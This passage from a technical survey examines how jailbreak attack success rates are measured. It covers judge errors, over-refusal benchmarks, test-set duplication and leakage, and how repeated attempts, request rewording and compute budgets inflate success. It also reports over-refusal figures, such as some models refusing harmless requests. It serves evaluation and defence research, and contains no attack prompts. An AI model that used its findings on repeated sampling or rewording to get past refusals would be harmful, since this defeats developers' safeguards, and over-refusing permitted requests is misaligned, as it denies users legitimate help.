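where *S* is the share of responses that a judge labels as non-violating. The plain requests are 1,200 prompts in 12 categories of harm, from MLCommons' existing safety benchmark. Software applies every attack technique to every prompt, so no technique or prompt counts more than another. The judge receives the original prompt along with each response, and it is the same judge in both conditions.

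In October 2025, Goel and colleagues reported results for 39 open-weight models, which they did not name. On average, 79.89% of responses were non-violating without an attack and 60.07% with one, so the share of violating responses roughly doubled, from about 20% to 40%. Each model also received one of five grades for each condition. Under attack, 29 models dropped by one grade, six dropped by two and four kept their grade.

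The gap can be small because a system already gives many violating responses without an attack. Sexual content had by far the smallest gap of the 12 categories, 6.4 points, but also the lowest share of non-violating responses, 59.3% without an attack and 52.9% with one. A model that answers every harmful request has a gap of zero, so the gap is meaningful only together with the two rates it comes from.

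The gap also averages over attack techniques of very different strength. All but one of the techniques lowered at least one model's score by more than 30 points, while the weakest had almost no effect on average. Suppose a test used 20 techniques, one of which lowered a system's score by 60 points while the others did nothing. The gap would be three points, but a real attacker would use the technique that worked. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that adding weak techniques dampens the score, and they don't present the gap as an assessment of risk.

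A more basic problem is that some of the gap could come from the judge rather than the models. The developers tested the judge on 921 items with known answers, altered with all the attack techniques. It labelled 17.1% of violating responses as safe and 29.7% of safe responses as violating. With these error rates, it would report at least 29.7% violations for any system, even one that never broke a rule. It reported only 20.1% without attacks, so its error rates must have been different on plain requests, where it probably raised fewer false alarms.

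It could even be a large part. If the measured error rates did apply to the responses under attack, the true share of violations among them would be

$$\frac{0.399 - 0.297}{1 - 0.171 - 0.297} \approx 0.19$$

This is about the same as the share measured by the judge without attacks. That share also contains errors, and the mix of responses in the 921 items may have been unusual, so the calculation doesn't establish that the true gap is near zero. But using the same judge in both conditions doesn't cancel its errors when the attacks change how often it makes them.

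MLCommons later came to a similar view. Its next release, version 0.7 (February 2026), contains a classification of attacks and a method for future tests. It keeps the paired comparison, but MLCommons (2026) states that it is not a benchmark release. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that nobody had yet measured the judge's reliability separately for each type of attack, and that publishing comparative scores without those measurements could mislead readers.

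MLCommons planned to release a full version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026 (*Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*), but in June 2026 it still listed version 0.5 as a draft release. The October 2025 averages are therefore best read as a trial of the method on models that are now old.

### Why the rate needs a second axis

An assistant that refuses every request has a Resilience Gap and an ASR of zero, so both figures should be reported with a false refusal rate.

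Testers measure over-refusal by sending harmless requests and counting the refusals. Ordinary requests, such as questions about delivery times, rarely trigger refusals, so researchers have built sets of harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a thread (a running part of a program). People wrote the prompts in XSTest and OKTest by hand, while OR-Bench and PHTest use automated methods to produce more of them. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) includes XSTest in a suite of five safety benchmarks, alongside tests of harmful requests.

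The false refusal rate depends heavily on which harmless requests the tester chooses, so the steering results from *PatchBench*'s deliberately difficult prompts are not comparable with Constitutional Classifiers' refusal rates on production traffic. For agents, counting refusals also misses tasks that the agent accepts but fails to complete. AgentDojo's utility measures cover these failures.

### FORTRESS

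Separate tests of attacks and false refusals often cover different subjects. If a model resists attacks about explosives and answers harmless questions about fraud, the two scores don't show whether it also refuses harmless questions about explosives. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by pairing each risky prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject. For example, it pairs a request for a laboratory protocol for a chemical weapon with a request for a protocol for aspirin.

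The public set has 500 such pairs, covering weapons, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity. For each risky prompt, experts also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a harmful answer would contain, such as specific quantities of ingredients. Three language models answer each question about the response, and the majority answer counts. The response's score is the percentage of questions answered yes, so two out of five gives a score of 40. The average risk score is the mean of these scores over all risky prompts.

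This score is an average, not an ASR. A score of 20 could mean that one response in five was fully harmful or that every response contained a fifth of the listed details, which are different dangers. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refuses, as judged by another language model that agreed with people in 95% of cases.

Knight and colleagues tested 26 models and published the results in June 2025. The following five show how widely the scores varied:

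| Model | Average risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8% |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.65 | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.6% |

The paper's abstract gives DeepSeek-R1's over-refusal score as 0.06, but its results table gives 0.60. The table must be right, since even one refusal out of 500 is 0.2%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score of the five models, but it refused more than one in five harmless requests, so whether it was the best depends on what a deployer needs. Similarly, Llama 3.1 405B was much safer than DeepSeek-R1 but refused more often. Higher over-refusal usually went with lower risk, as one would expect if much of the difference between models lay in how readily they refuse. But Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash had relatively high scores for both risk and over-refusal.

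FORTRESS also illustrates the previous-model baseline. Scale AI's *Fortress*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, uses over 1,010 risky prompts, including a private set. As it stood in September 2026, it had these scores for three successive models from Anthropic:

| Model | Average risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.01 | 4.45% |
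| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.37 | 5.04% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's risk score was nearly three times as high as its predecessor's, but its over-refusal score fell by almost 17 percentage points, so the change was largely a trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Claude Sonnet 4 then had a much lower risk score than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with nearly the same over-refusal, which suggests that it had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

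The leaderboard is less useful for newer models because it has over-refusal scores only for the 26 older ones. It gives Meta's Muse Spark a risk score of 20.22 and Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 20.52, but a reader can't tell whether a low risk score reflects better judgement or a greater tendency to refuse.

Even a paired test like this can understate false refusals. A model can easily tell a nerve agent from aspirin, but a real chemist may need to ask about a pesticide that is chemically close to a nerve agent. Each static prompt is also a single message, so the scores don't cover longer conversations in which an attacker tries several approaches.

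### When almost every request is harmless

FORTRESS has as many harmless prompts as risky ones, but real traffic doesn't. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful and that a classifier catches 95% of those while flagging only 0.05% of the rest. A million requests would then divide as follows:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 500 | 999,400 | 999,900 |
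| Total | 595 | 999,405 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 595 flagged requests, or about 16%, are harmful. In general, if *π* is the share of requests that are harmful, *t* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

On a test set that is half harmful, the same classifier would be right in 99.95% of its flags.

Even if the classifier caught every harmful request, the share of its flags that were correct would rise only from 16% to 17%. To raise that share to 50%, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.0095%, roughly a fifth of its original value.

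The harm from false flags, which make up 84% of all flags, depends on what the system does with a flag. If it only blocks a reply, 500 people in a million have to rephrase a question, which many deployers would accept. If it closes the customer's account or reports them to the police, the same classifier would be unacceptable without a further check.

A second classifier can provide that check, as in a cascade. About one in six of the 595 flagged requests is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 of all requests. Suppose the second classifier also catches 95% of harmful requests but flags 1% of harmless ones, and that its errors are unrelated to those of the first. It would flag about 90 harmful requests and five harmless ones, so about 95% of the final flags would be correct. However, the two classifiers together would miss about ten of the 100 harmful requests, while the first alone would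 miss five.

These numbers also limit what a deployer can learn from live traffic. The shop can easily count the requests its classifier flags, but it has to review a sample to estimate how many of those flags are correct. To count its missed attacks, the shop would have to search the requests the classifier let through, and in this example only five of those almost one million requests are harmful.

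### Comparing defences at an equal false-refusal rate

Suppose a vendor offers the shop classifier A, with an ASR of 6%, and a competitor offers classifier B, with an ASR of 9%. A seems better until the shop learns that A blocks 4% of legitimate requests and B blocks 1%. Since each classifier has a threshold, the shop can raise A's until it also blocks 1%:

| System | False refusal rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|
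| No classifier | 0% | 45% |
| A, as delivered | 4% | 6% |
| A, with a higher threshold | 1% | 15% |
| B, as delivered | 1% | 9% |

At a false refusal rate of 1%, B is the better classifier. A's lower ASR came from a stricter setting.

To make this comparison properly, the shop first collects legitimate requests from its own traffic and picks the share of them it is willing to block. It adjusts each classifier's threshold until the whole system, including the model's own refusals, blocks that share. It then tests both versions on new legitimate requests, because reusing the first ones would make the false refusal rates look more equal than they are. It also tests both versions on the same attacked requests. These results form pairs, so McNemar's test applies as before, with A and B in place of the undefended and defended systems.

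The set of legitimate requests has to be large. Five refusals out of 500 give a rate of 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 2.3%, so if two classifiers both block 1% of the set, the true rate of one could still be several times that of the other. With 100 refusals out of 10,000, the interval narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%.

When a defence has no threshold to adjust, a tester can try several wordings of a system prompt, measure both rates for each, and compare those that block about the same share of legitimate requests. Published results occasionally allow a similar comparison. On the FORTRESS leaderboard, o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 have almost identical over-refusal scores (5.05% and 5.04%), but their risk scores are 19.38 and 24.37, each with a margin of about three points. This is fairly good evidence that o1 separated risky from harmless prompts better on that test, though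 a prompt-by-prompt comparison would be stronger.

Where no match exists, random blocking is a useful minimum standard. A program that blocked 4% of all requests at random would reduce the shop's ASR from 45% to 43.2%, so A is clearly doing more than refusing at random. But this comparison doesn't show which of two real defences is better, and their order can reverse at a different false refusal rate. A might beat B if the shop were willing to block 4% of legitimate requests, so a tester should publish the ASR at several false refusal rates, or at least state the one used.

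## How the choice of test prompts changes the rate

Even when two defences block the same share of legitimate requests, their attack success rates depend on which forbidden requests the tester picked. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, sent plain requests from three public sets to a range of models, without an attack and with the same judge throughout. Four of the models complied at these rates:

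| Model | AdvBench | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.35% | 21.50% | 8.68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.14% | 14.00% | 1.74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.93% | 11.00% | 0.35% |
| GPT-4o | 0.00% | 0.50% | 0.00% |

Qwen's attack success rate is about five times as high on HarmBench as on AdvBench. Llama looks less safe than Qwen on AdvBench but safer on the other two sets.

### Where the common sets came from

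Zou and colleagues released AdvBench in 2023, along with an automated attack. According to the 2025 survey *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*, AdvBench began with 500 harmful strings and 500 instructions on subjects such as threats, misinformation and cybercrime, and later grew to 574 strings and 520 instructions. Researchers mostly use the 520 instructions as base requests.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, wanted to cover more kinds of harm. They had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. With this summary as a guide, they wrote requests that, in their judgement, most reasonable people would not want a public model to fulfil. The set has 510 requests of four kinds, and comes with a classifier for judging the responses:

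| Kind | Number | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200 | A self-contained request, modelled on AdvBench and a 2023 competition |
| Contextual | 100 | A request that refers to an accompanying text |
| Copyright | 100 | A request to reproduce protected material |
| Multimodal | 110 | A request about an image |

The contextual and multimodal requests are included partly because a search engine can already answer many of the standard ones. A web search is much less useful for writing a misleading email to a particular voter.

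Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, objected that many older sets contained duplicates and requests that no model could fulfil. Their set has only 100 requests, in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. They wrote 55 of these, took 18 from AdvBench, and took the other 27 from HarmBench and the 2023 competition together. Each request has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. The counterpart to a request for a fake charity's business plan, for example, is a question about businesses that have misused donations. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that developers might disagree about some of the counterparts.

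These sets are still widely used. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming (testing a system by attacking it) and found that AdvBench was the most reused set. In 53 of the papers, the researchers also took their list of risks from earlier work.

Two studies that name the same test set may have used different requests. Golchin and Wetter used HarmBench's 200 standard requests, while *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports a HarmBench set of 300. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) lists evaluations that used as few as 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts, and notes that researchers often say little about how they chose them.

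The choice of subset can change the result. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) reports that contextual requests substantially raise the success of jailbreaks. If attacks succeed on 5% of HarmBench's 200 standard requests and 20% of its 100 contextual ones, the ASR is 5% on the standard requests alone and 10% on both groups together. A paper could report either figure as its HarmBench result.

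### The requests tested and the requests they stand for

Nobody cares much about the 200 requests on a tester's list for their own sake. They stand for a larger population of requests that people might make, which Chouldechova and colleagues call the goal distribution. The quantity of interest is

$$\alpha = \sum_{P} w(P)\,s(P)$$

where *w(P)* is the share of request *P* in that population and *s(P)* is the probability that an attack on it succeeds. An ordinary ASR gives every tested request the same weight. It is a good estimate of *α* only if the tested requests resemble the population.

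The right population of requests depends on the question. To learn how often its assistant issues improper refunds, the shop should sample from the requests that dishonest customers send. A developer worried about weapons might give most of the weight to a few rare kinds of request. The public sets match neither population, since their designers chose the topics and the number of requests on each.

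A confidence interval doesn't cover this problem, because it applies only to new prompts from the same source.

### Requests that break no rule

A test set can also contain requests that aren't violations. For a large comparison of jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories in the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Even with no attack and one response per request, the success rate ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna 7B. In some categories, such as adult content, it reached 80% to 94%.

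Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests to find out whether these models were very unsafe or many of the requests were harmless. One request in the adult content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how adult websites charge for subscriptions. A model can answer both without violating the policies under any reasonable reading.

They then checked all ten requests on political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. It banned political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. They concluded that answering one of the requests, which Llama 3 refused, would clearly break the policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering the other two would clearly not break it.

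The borderline requests had several faults. Many asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign emails, without giving the details it would need. Some did not mention that the campaign was political, so the model could treat them as ordinary marketing. Others asked how a person might do something that the policy forbids the model to do. The policy also bans "facilitating" such activities, but it is unclear whether general advice counts.

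Chu and colleagues reported that attacks in this category, which OpenAI bans, succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But if only one request in ten is a clear violation, clear violations can account for at most ten percentage points of that rate. The rest depends on whether one counts the other requests as violations.

Chouldechova and colleagues classified the requests using their own judgement, and they show how they classified each request for only one of the 16 categories. A request that is borderline under OpenAI's policy might clearly break one of the other four policies. Even so, the borderline requests are poor evidence for Chu and colleagues' claim, which was about OpenAI's policy.

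The older sets have the same problem to a lesser degree. Beyer and colleagues point out that AdvBench includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some places. They recommend that sets for comparing different developers' models include only content that most developers forbid. None of these sets covers the shop's refund rule, so the shop should write its own requests and note which sentence of its policy each would break.

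### Duplicates and wear

Golchin and Wetter looked for near-duplicates by converting each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests scored 0.95 or higher against another request in the set. When they merged requests using a threshold of 0.9, 207 were left. The same step removed none of HarmBench's 200 standard requests.

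Some repetition is normal in any set on a narrow subject, so Golchin and Wetter made the same comparison with an equally large sample of mathematics problems. At a looser threshold of 0.85, nearly 94% of the problems were unique, compared with about 11% of AdvBench. Both researchers work for Labelbox, a data vendor that may benefit if free public sets look poor, but anyone can repeat the count because AdvBench is public.

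When a test set contains several versions of the same request, that request has more weight in the rate. Suppose a set has 100 requests, of which 40 are versions of the same request for a bomb and the other 60 are all different. A system that refuses every version of the bomb request and complies with 12 of the others has a rate of 12%. If the tester counts the bomb request once, the rate is 12 out of 61, or about 20%. If the system also complied with every version of the bomb request, the first rate would rise to 52% and the second to about 21%. Rewordings still help test whether a defence depends on particular phrases, but the tester should count them as several attempts at one base request.

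Public sets also become less useful as models improve or developers train on similar requests. In Golchin and Wetter's test, seven of the ten models complied with fewer than 3% of the remaining AdvBench requests when there was no attack, so the plain requests can hardly distinguish those seven models.

Golchin and Wetter argue that models refuse the requests in public test sets mainly because of their openly criminal wording, which a real attacker would avoid. After they had GPT-5.1 reword the AdvBench requests, the average attack success rate rose from 3.86% to 87.54%. They conclude that the public sets overstate safety. However, the rewording is itself an attack, so they are comparing a baseline with an attacked rate, and the 3.86% may be accurate for people who ask plainly. GPT-5.1 did the judging as well as the rewording. Still, the result is good evidence that a rate measured on AdvBench's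 wording doesn't carry over to the same requests worded differently.

### The mix of categories

Two systems can swap places just because their testers used different proportions of easy and hard categories. Suppose system A fails on 2% of weapons requests and 40% of misinformation requests, while system B fails on 6% and 44%. A is better in both categories. But A's tester uses 20% weapons requests and 80% misinformation, and B's tester does the reverse:

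$$\text{A: } 0.2 \times 2\% + 0.8 \times 40\% = 32.4\% \qquad \text{B: } 0.8 \times 6\% + 0.2 \times 44\% = 13.6\%$$

B now looks more than twice as safe as A. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The remedy is to report the rate for each category and then combine the rates with the same weights for both systems:

| Mix of weapons and misinformation | System A | System B |
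|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 32.4% | 36.4% |
| 50% and 50% | 21.0% | 25.0% |
| 80% and 20% | 9.6% | 13.6% |

A is four points better in every row. Readers can do the calculation from the category rates without repeating the tests, but not from the totals of 32.4% and 13.6% alone.

When each system is better in one category, no choice of weights is neutral. Suppose system C never fails on weapons requests but fails on 50% of misinformation requests. Its combined rate is lower than A's only if weapons requests have more than five sixths of the weight. A deployer who fears weapons far more than misinformation could reasonably choose C, but a single published total would not show that C is better on weapons requests.

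Reweighting also needs enough requests in each category. If A failed on two of 100 weapons requests, the 95% interval for its weapons rate runs from about 0.6% to 7%, which includes B's 6%.

Reweighting also can't help if one tester's weapons requests were harder than the other's. For the same reason, Chouldechova and colleagues warn against concluding that a system is more vulnerable to one kind of harm than another. The hate speech requests might be much harder than the adult content requests. The comparison makes sense if both groups are samples of what users actually ask, because it then shows which kind of violation is more common in use. The simplest way to compare systems is to run them all on the same requests.

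### Languages other than English

The language of the test prompts matters in the same way as their category, and most common sets use only one language. Beyer and colleagues note that prompts are generally in English, although recent work suggests that models need specific training data to behave safely in each language.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) cites research in which ChatGPT gave unsafe output in 80.92% of cases in languages with little training text. It also cites a study of ten languages in which models were safer in widely used languages under plain requests, but more vulnerable in those languages under attack. Both findings are second-hand here, and the ChatGPT figure concerns an old model. If the second study is right, a tester can't estimate the rate in another language by adding a few points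 to the English rate.

A shop with customers in Canada would therefore need separate rates for English and French, which it could weight by its traffic in each language. Translating the English requests may not be enough. Chouldechova and colleagues, using Canada as an example, say that the definition of toxic speech should be the same in both languages but the test has to suit each language and its culture.

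### Leakage

A public set of test prompts becomes less informative once people build defences with it. If a developer trains a guard classifier on AdvBench and then reports how well it blocks AdvBench requests, the classifier may have learned those requests, or just their style, rather than how to recognise harm. Mazeika and colleagues tried to prevent this by splitting HarmBench into 100 requests for development and 410 for testing. They forbid tuning a defence on the test requests or on others with the same meaning.

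When test sets borrow requests from one another, it is hard to avoid testing a defence on requests it was tuned on. For example, 18 of JailbreakBench's 100 requests come from AdvBench, which may have been used to tune the defence. If such a defence blocks all 18 but fails on 20% of the other 82, the measured attack success rate is 16.4%, which understates the 20% rate on unfamiliar requests.

Beyer and colleagues found a sign that defences also learn the format of a test. HarmBench supplies a sample harmful answer for each request, which some attacks try to make the model produce. Almost all of these answers begin with the same phrase. The researchers gave several models a harmless request about a software library and measured the probability of an answer with that opening. Many models with extra safety training gave it an extremely low probability, probably because their training data used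 similar openings. Such a model would resist attacks that aim for this phrase but might be no harder to attack in other ways.

Young tested ten guard classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 that he had written for the study. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, the best overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. For Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the gap was only 6.5 percentage points. Young suggests that the larger gaps may come from training on the public prompts.

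Part of Qwen3Guard's gap arises because 500 of the public prompts were harmless but only ten of the new ones were. That difference can't explain most of the gap, though. To reach 91.0% on the public prompts, the classifier must have caught at least 85% of the harmful ones, even if it judged every harmless one correctly. It caught at most 36% of the new harmful ones.

But the new prompts also differed in style, since many presented a harmful request as business or academic work. They may simply have been harder. To measure the effect of leakage alone, a tester would need new prompts of the same kind as the public ones.

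*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop. A detector called protectai-v2 scored perfectly on a test that overlapped with public data but caught none of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because those requests are in plain words with no attack applied, and a detector built to recognise attacks might reasonably not flag them.

### Fixed, private and refreshed sets

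With a fixed public set, other researchers can repeat a test, run a new defence on the same requests and examine the requests for faults. Chouldechova and colleagues could show that the political requests were faulty only because Chu and colleagues had published them.

A private test set is much harder to train on. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, keeps its test items private, publishes scores on a leaderboard and releases only examples that are not in the live test. Its developers point out that contamination can sometimes be detected but never undone. With a private set, however, readers have to trust whoever runs the test to have chosen valid requests.

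Beyer and colleagues propose that the maintainers of a test set release new requests regularly, perhaps every quarter. Models can now write these cheaply. *SSP-Bench* (2026) has a model generate requests from older collections and reports of real incidents. The model must write short, direct requests of one to three sentences that cover the same or related harms without copying. New requests of this kind reduce memorisation, but they may keep the narrow style of the older sets, and someone still has to check that each is a real violation.

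A new set may also be easier or harder than the last one. If a system's ASR was 8% on the spring set and its successor's is 5% on the autumn set, the tester should run the old system on the autumn set too. If the old system also gets 5%, the results are not evidence of improvement.

The best way to test a defence that many people will rely on is probably to write one large pool of requests, publish a random half and keep the other half private. Outsiders can then check whether the published requests are valid. Because the halves differ only by chance, a defence that does much worse on the private half has probably benefited from leakage. With 500 requests in each half, attack success rates of 6% on the published half and 15% on the private half would differ by nine percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points.

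## How attempts and attacker effort change the rate

The attack success rate depends on how many times the tester tries each request, even if every request on the shop's list is a real violation and no developer has trained on any of them. A model that refuses a request once may comply on the next attempt.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose an attack on one request succeeds with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability that all *K* attempts fail is that number multiplied by itself *K* times. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

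$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If *p* is 1%, this probability grows as follows:

| Attempts | Probability of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 392 | 98.1% |

A system that resists 99% of attempts sounds safe, but an attacker with a script and some patience will almost certainly get through.

The best-of-K rate for a test set is the average of these probabilities over its *n* requests, each with its own *p*:

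$$\text{ASR}_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right]$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that putting the average *p* into the first formula doesn't generally give the same result. The difference can be enormous. Here are three invented systems with the same one-shot rate:

| System | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 10% of the time | 10% | 65.1% | 99.5% |
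| Half succeed 20% of the time, half never | 10% | 44.6% | 50.0% |
| One in ten always succeeds, the rest never | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The shop would want to respond differently to the first and last systems. In the last, 20 of the 200 requests always succeed, so the shop can look them up and write a rule for them. In the first, no request stands out, and a persistent customer can eventually get any of them granted. A test with a single attempt per request can't distinguish the two systems.

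To tell them apart, the tester has to repeat each request and record how often it succeeds. If *s* of *N* attempts on a request succeeded, the probability that a random selection of *K* of them contains a success is

$$1-\binom{N-s}{K}\Big/\binom{N}{K}$$

A request that succeeds in three of 50 attempts has a best-of-10 rate of 49.6%. If testers publish the success count for every request, readers can work out the rate for any number of attempts up to 50. Researchers rarely keep such detailed records, so Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their analysis.

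Real attempts are often not independent. If the decoding software always picks the most probable token, repeating a request normally produces the same reply, so it doesn't improve the attacker's chances. An attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than the formula predicts. If the shop closes an attacker's account after five flagged messages, the attacker won't get to make 50 attempts.

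A judge's false positives also accumulate across attempts. If the judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless replies as successes, independently each time, then 50 failed attempts have a 39.5% chance of producing at least one false success.

### 89% against 31%

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixed the two kinds of rate. In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested a new attack and an older one on Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported success rates of 89% for the new attack and 31% for the older one, and concluded that the new attack was more effective.

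For the new attack, the researchers generated 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings of the decoding software. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed only that one. For the older attack, they generated one response per request. The new attack's 89% is therefore close to a best-of-392 rate, while the older attack's 31% is a single-attempt rate. As the table above shows, an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

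The scoring model matters because a real attacker has to recognise which of the 392 responses is useful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the success rate was only modestly lower when the scoring model picked the response than when the judge did, so the large number of responses remains the main problem with the comparison.

They then tested whether the decoding settings made the models easier to attack. For the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, they generated 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests under each setting. The one-shot rate stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the software picks tokens), but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature.

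The cause was the same as in the table of invented systems. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from almost no chance to a small one. The average chance of success hardly changed, but over 49 attempts many of the small chances led to a success. The settings helped mainly because the attacker could try repeatedly and keep the best result.

The older attack was not necessarily better. Its single response came after 500 steps of search for an effective input, so it may have taken more computation than the 392 responses. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would use 392 of the inputs the older attack produced during its search and count the attack as successful on a request if any of them worked.

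### Trying the plain request again

A best-of-K rate also needs a baseline with the same number of attempts. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks on eight models, using 160 requests, many of which broke no clear rule. They gave the attacks about 50 attempts per request but sent each plain request only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time, and the best attack reached 88%, with a margin of four points.

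Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests to that model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. They caution that the 83% and the 88% aren't directly comparable because they couldn't use the identical judge, although they expect the two judges to agree on most responses. Most of the other attacks had rates below 60%, so repeating a plain request may have worked better than many methods designed to defeat the model's training.

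This result concerns one old model and a set of requests with known faults, so it is weak evidence of how often current models break their rules. But it supports a sensible minimum standard for research on attacks, which is that anyone who claims a high best-of-50 rate should show that the attack beats 50 repetitions of the plain request. Tests of defences should also repeat the plain request. If the shop's new classifier stops elaborate attacks but lets through one plain request in a hundred at random, a test with a single plain request per goal will probably miss the problem.

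### What "best" refers to

Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers use "Top-1" for at least two different attack success rates. Some count a request as a successful attack if any of the attacks works on it, while others calculate a separate rate for each attack and report the highest.

Suppose ten attacks each succeed on a different tenth of the requests. The rate is 100% under the first definition, which describes an attacker who can try all ten attacks on each request, since one of them will work. It is 10% under the second, which describes an attacker who has to choose one attack and use it on every request.

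Picking the best attack inflates its measured success rate if the tester picks and measures it on the same requests. If 100 independent attacks each have a true success rate of 10% and are tested on 20 requests, the best-scoring attack will more likely than not succeed on at least six, a measured rate of 30% or more. To avoid this, the tester can select the best attack on one set of requests and measure it on another.

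### Counting effort instead of attempts

The number of attempts is a poor measure of attacker effort, because one attempt may be a single typed sentence while another takes hours of computation. *Fair ASR* (2026) observes that many comparisons use the same requests and judge for every attack but let each attack keep its original search settings. It proposes giving every attack the same number of calls to the target model.

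Researchers have also tried to combine success and effort in one number. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives full credit to an attack that succeeds in one step, less credit the more steps it needs, and none if it fails. An attack that always succeeds after many steps can get the same score as one that only sometimes succeeds but does so in one step, although the shop might need different defences against them.

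*TRACE* (2026) instead divides the average effort per request by the ASR to get the effort needed for one success, then compares that figure with and without the defence. If attackers average five queries per request on the undefended shop and succeed on 45% of requests, each success takes about 11 queries. If they average ten queries per request on the defended shop and succeed on 6%, each success takes about 167 queries, or 15 times as many.

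The number of queries per success is easy to interpret, but it depends on when the tester gives up. Suppose that six of 100 requests succeed at the first attempt and the other 94 never do. With a limit of ten queries per request, the tester uses 946 queries, or 158 per success. With a limit of 100, the tester uses 9,406, or 1,568 per success. The defence would seem about ten times stronger only because the tester was more persistent.

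A curve avoids this problem by showing the success rate at every level of effort. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which tests agents over several turns, borrows the method from survival analysis, a branch of statistics used in medical trials. A request "survives" until an attack first succeeds on it. If no attack has succeeded when the budget runs out, the request counts only as unbroken up to that point. Readers can then compare two tests at any level of effort that both reached.

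### Compute

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, plot such curves against computation. They estimate the number of arithmetic operations for one pass through a model as

$$C \approx 2NL$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *L* is the number of tokens. They then add up the passes through the target, the judge and any model that helps the attacker. For each query limit up to ten, they plot the average computation spent per request against the share of requests that succeeded. They also report how much computation it takes to reach half of the requests.

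They tested three attacks. One uses ready-made templates, another runs a second language model, and the most expensive needs the target's weights and over a hundred passes through the target per step. These are the results for two sizes of Qwen2.5 on HarmBench's 200 standard requests, with computation in trillions of operations:

| Attack | ASR, 0.5B model | ASR, 7B model | To reach half, 0.5B | To reach half, 7B |
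|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 99% | 94% | 8.2 | 22.8 |
| With a second model | 99% | 97% | 15.5 | 38.9 |
| With the target's weights | 99% | 73% | 20.0 | 399.7 |

On the smaller model, the attacks have the same ASR, but the one that uses the most computation needs more than twice as much as the one that uses the least. On the larger model, it needs about 18 times as much and succeeds less often. An attacker who can choose would use the templates, so resistance to the most computation-heavy attack gives little practical protection.

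The compute-heavy attack needs twenty times as much computation against the larger model, mostly because that model has about 15 times as many parameters. Each pass through it therefore takes about 15 times as much computation, even if the model is no harder to attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues interpret the twentyfold rise as evidence that larger models resist the attack better, but the fall in ASR from 99% to 73% is better evidence of resistance.

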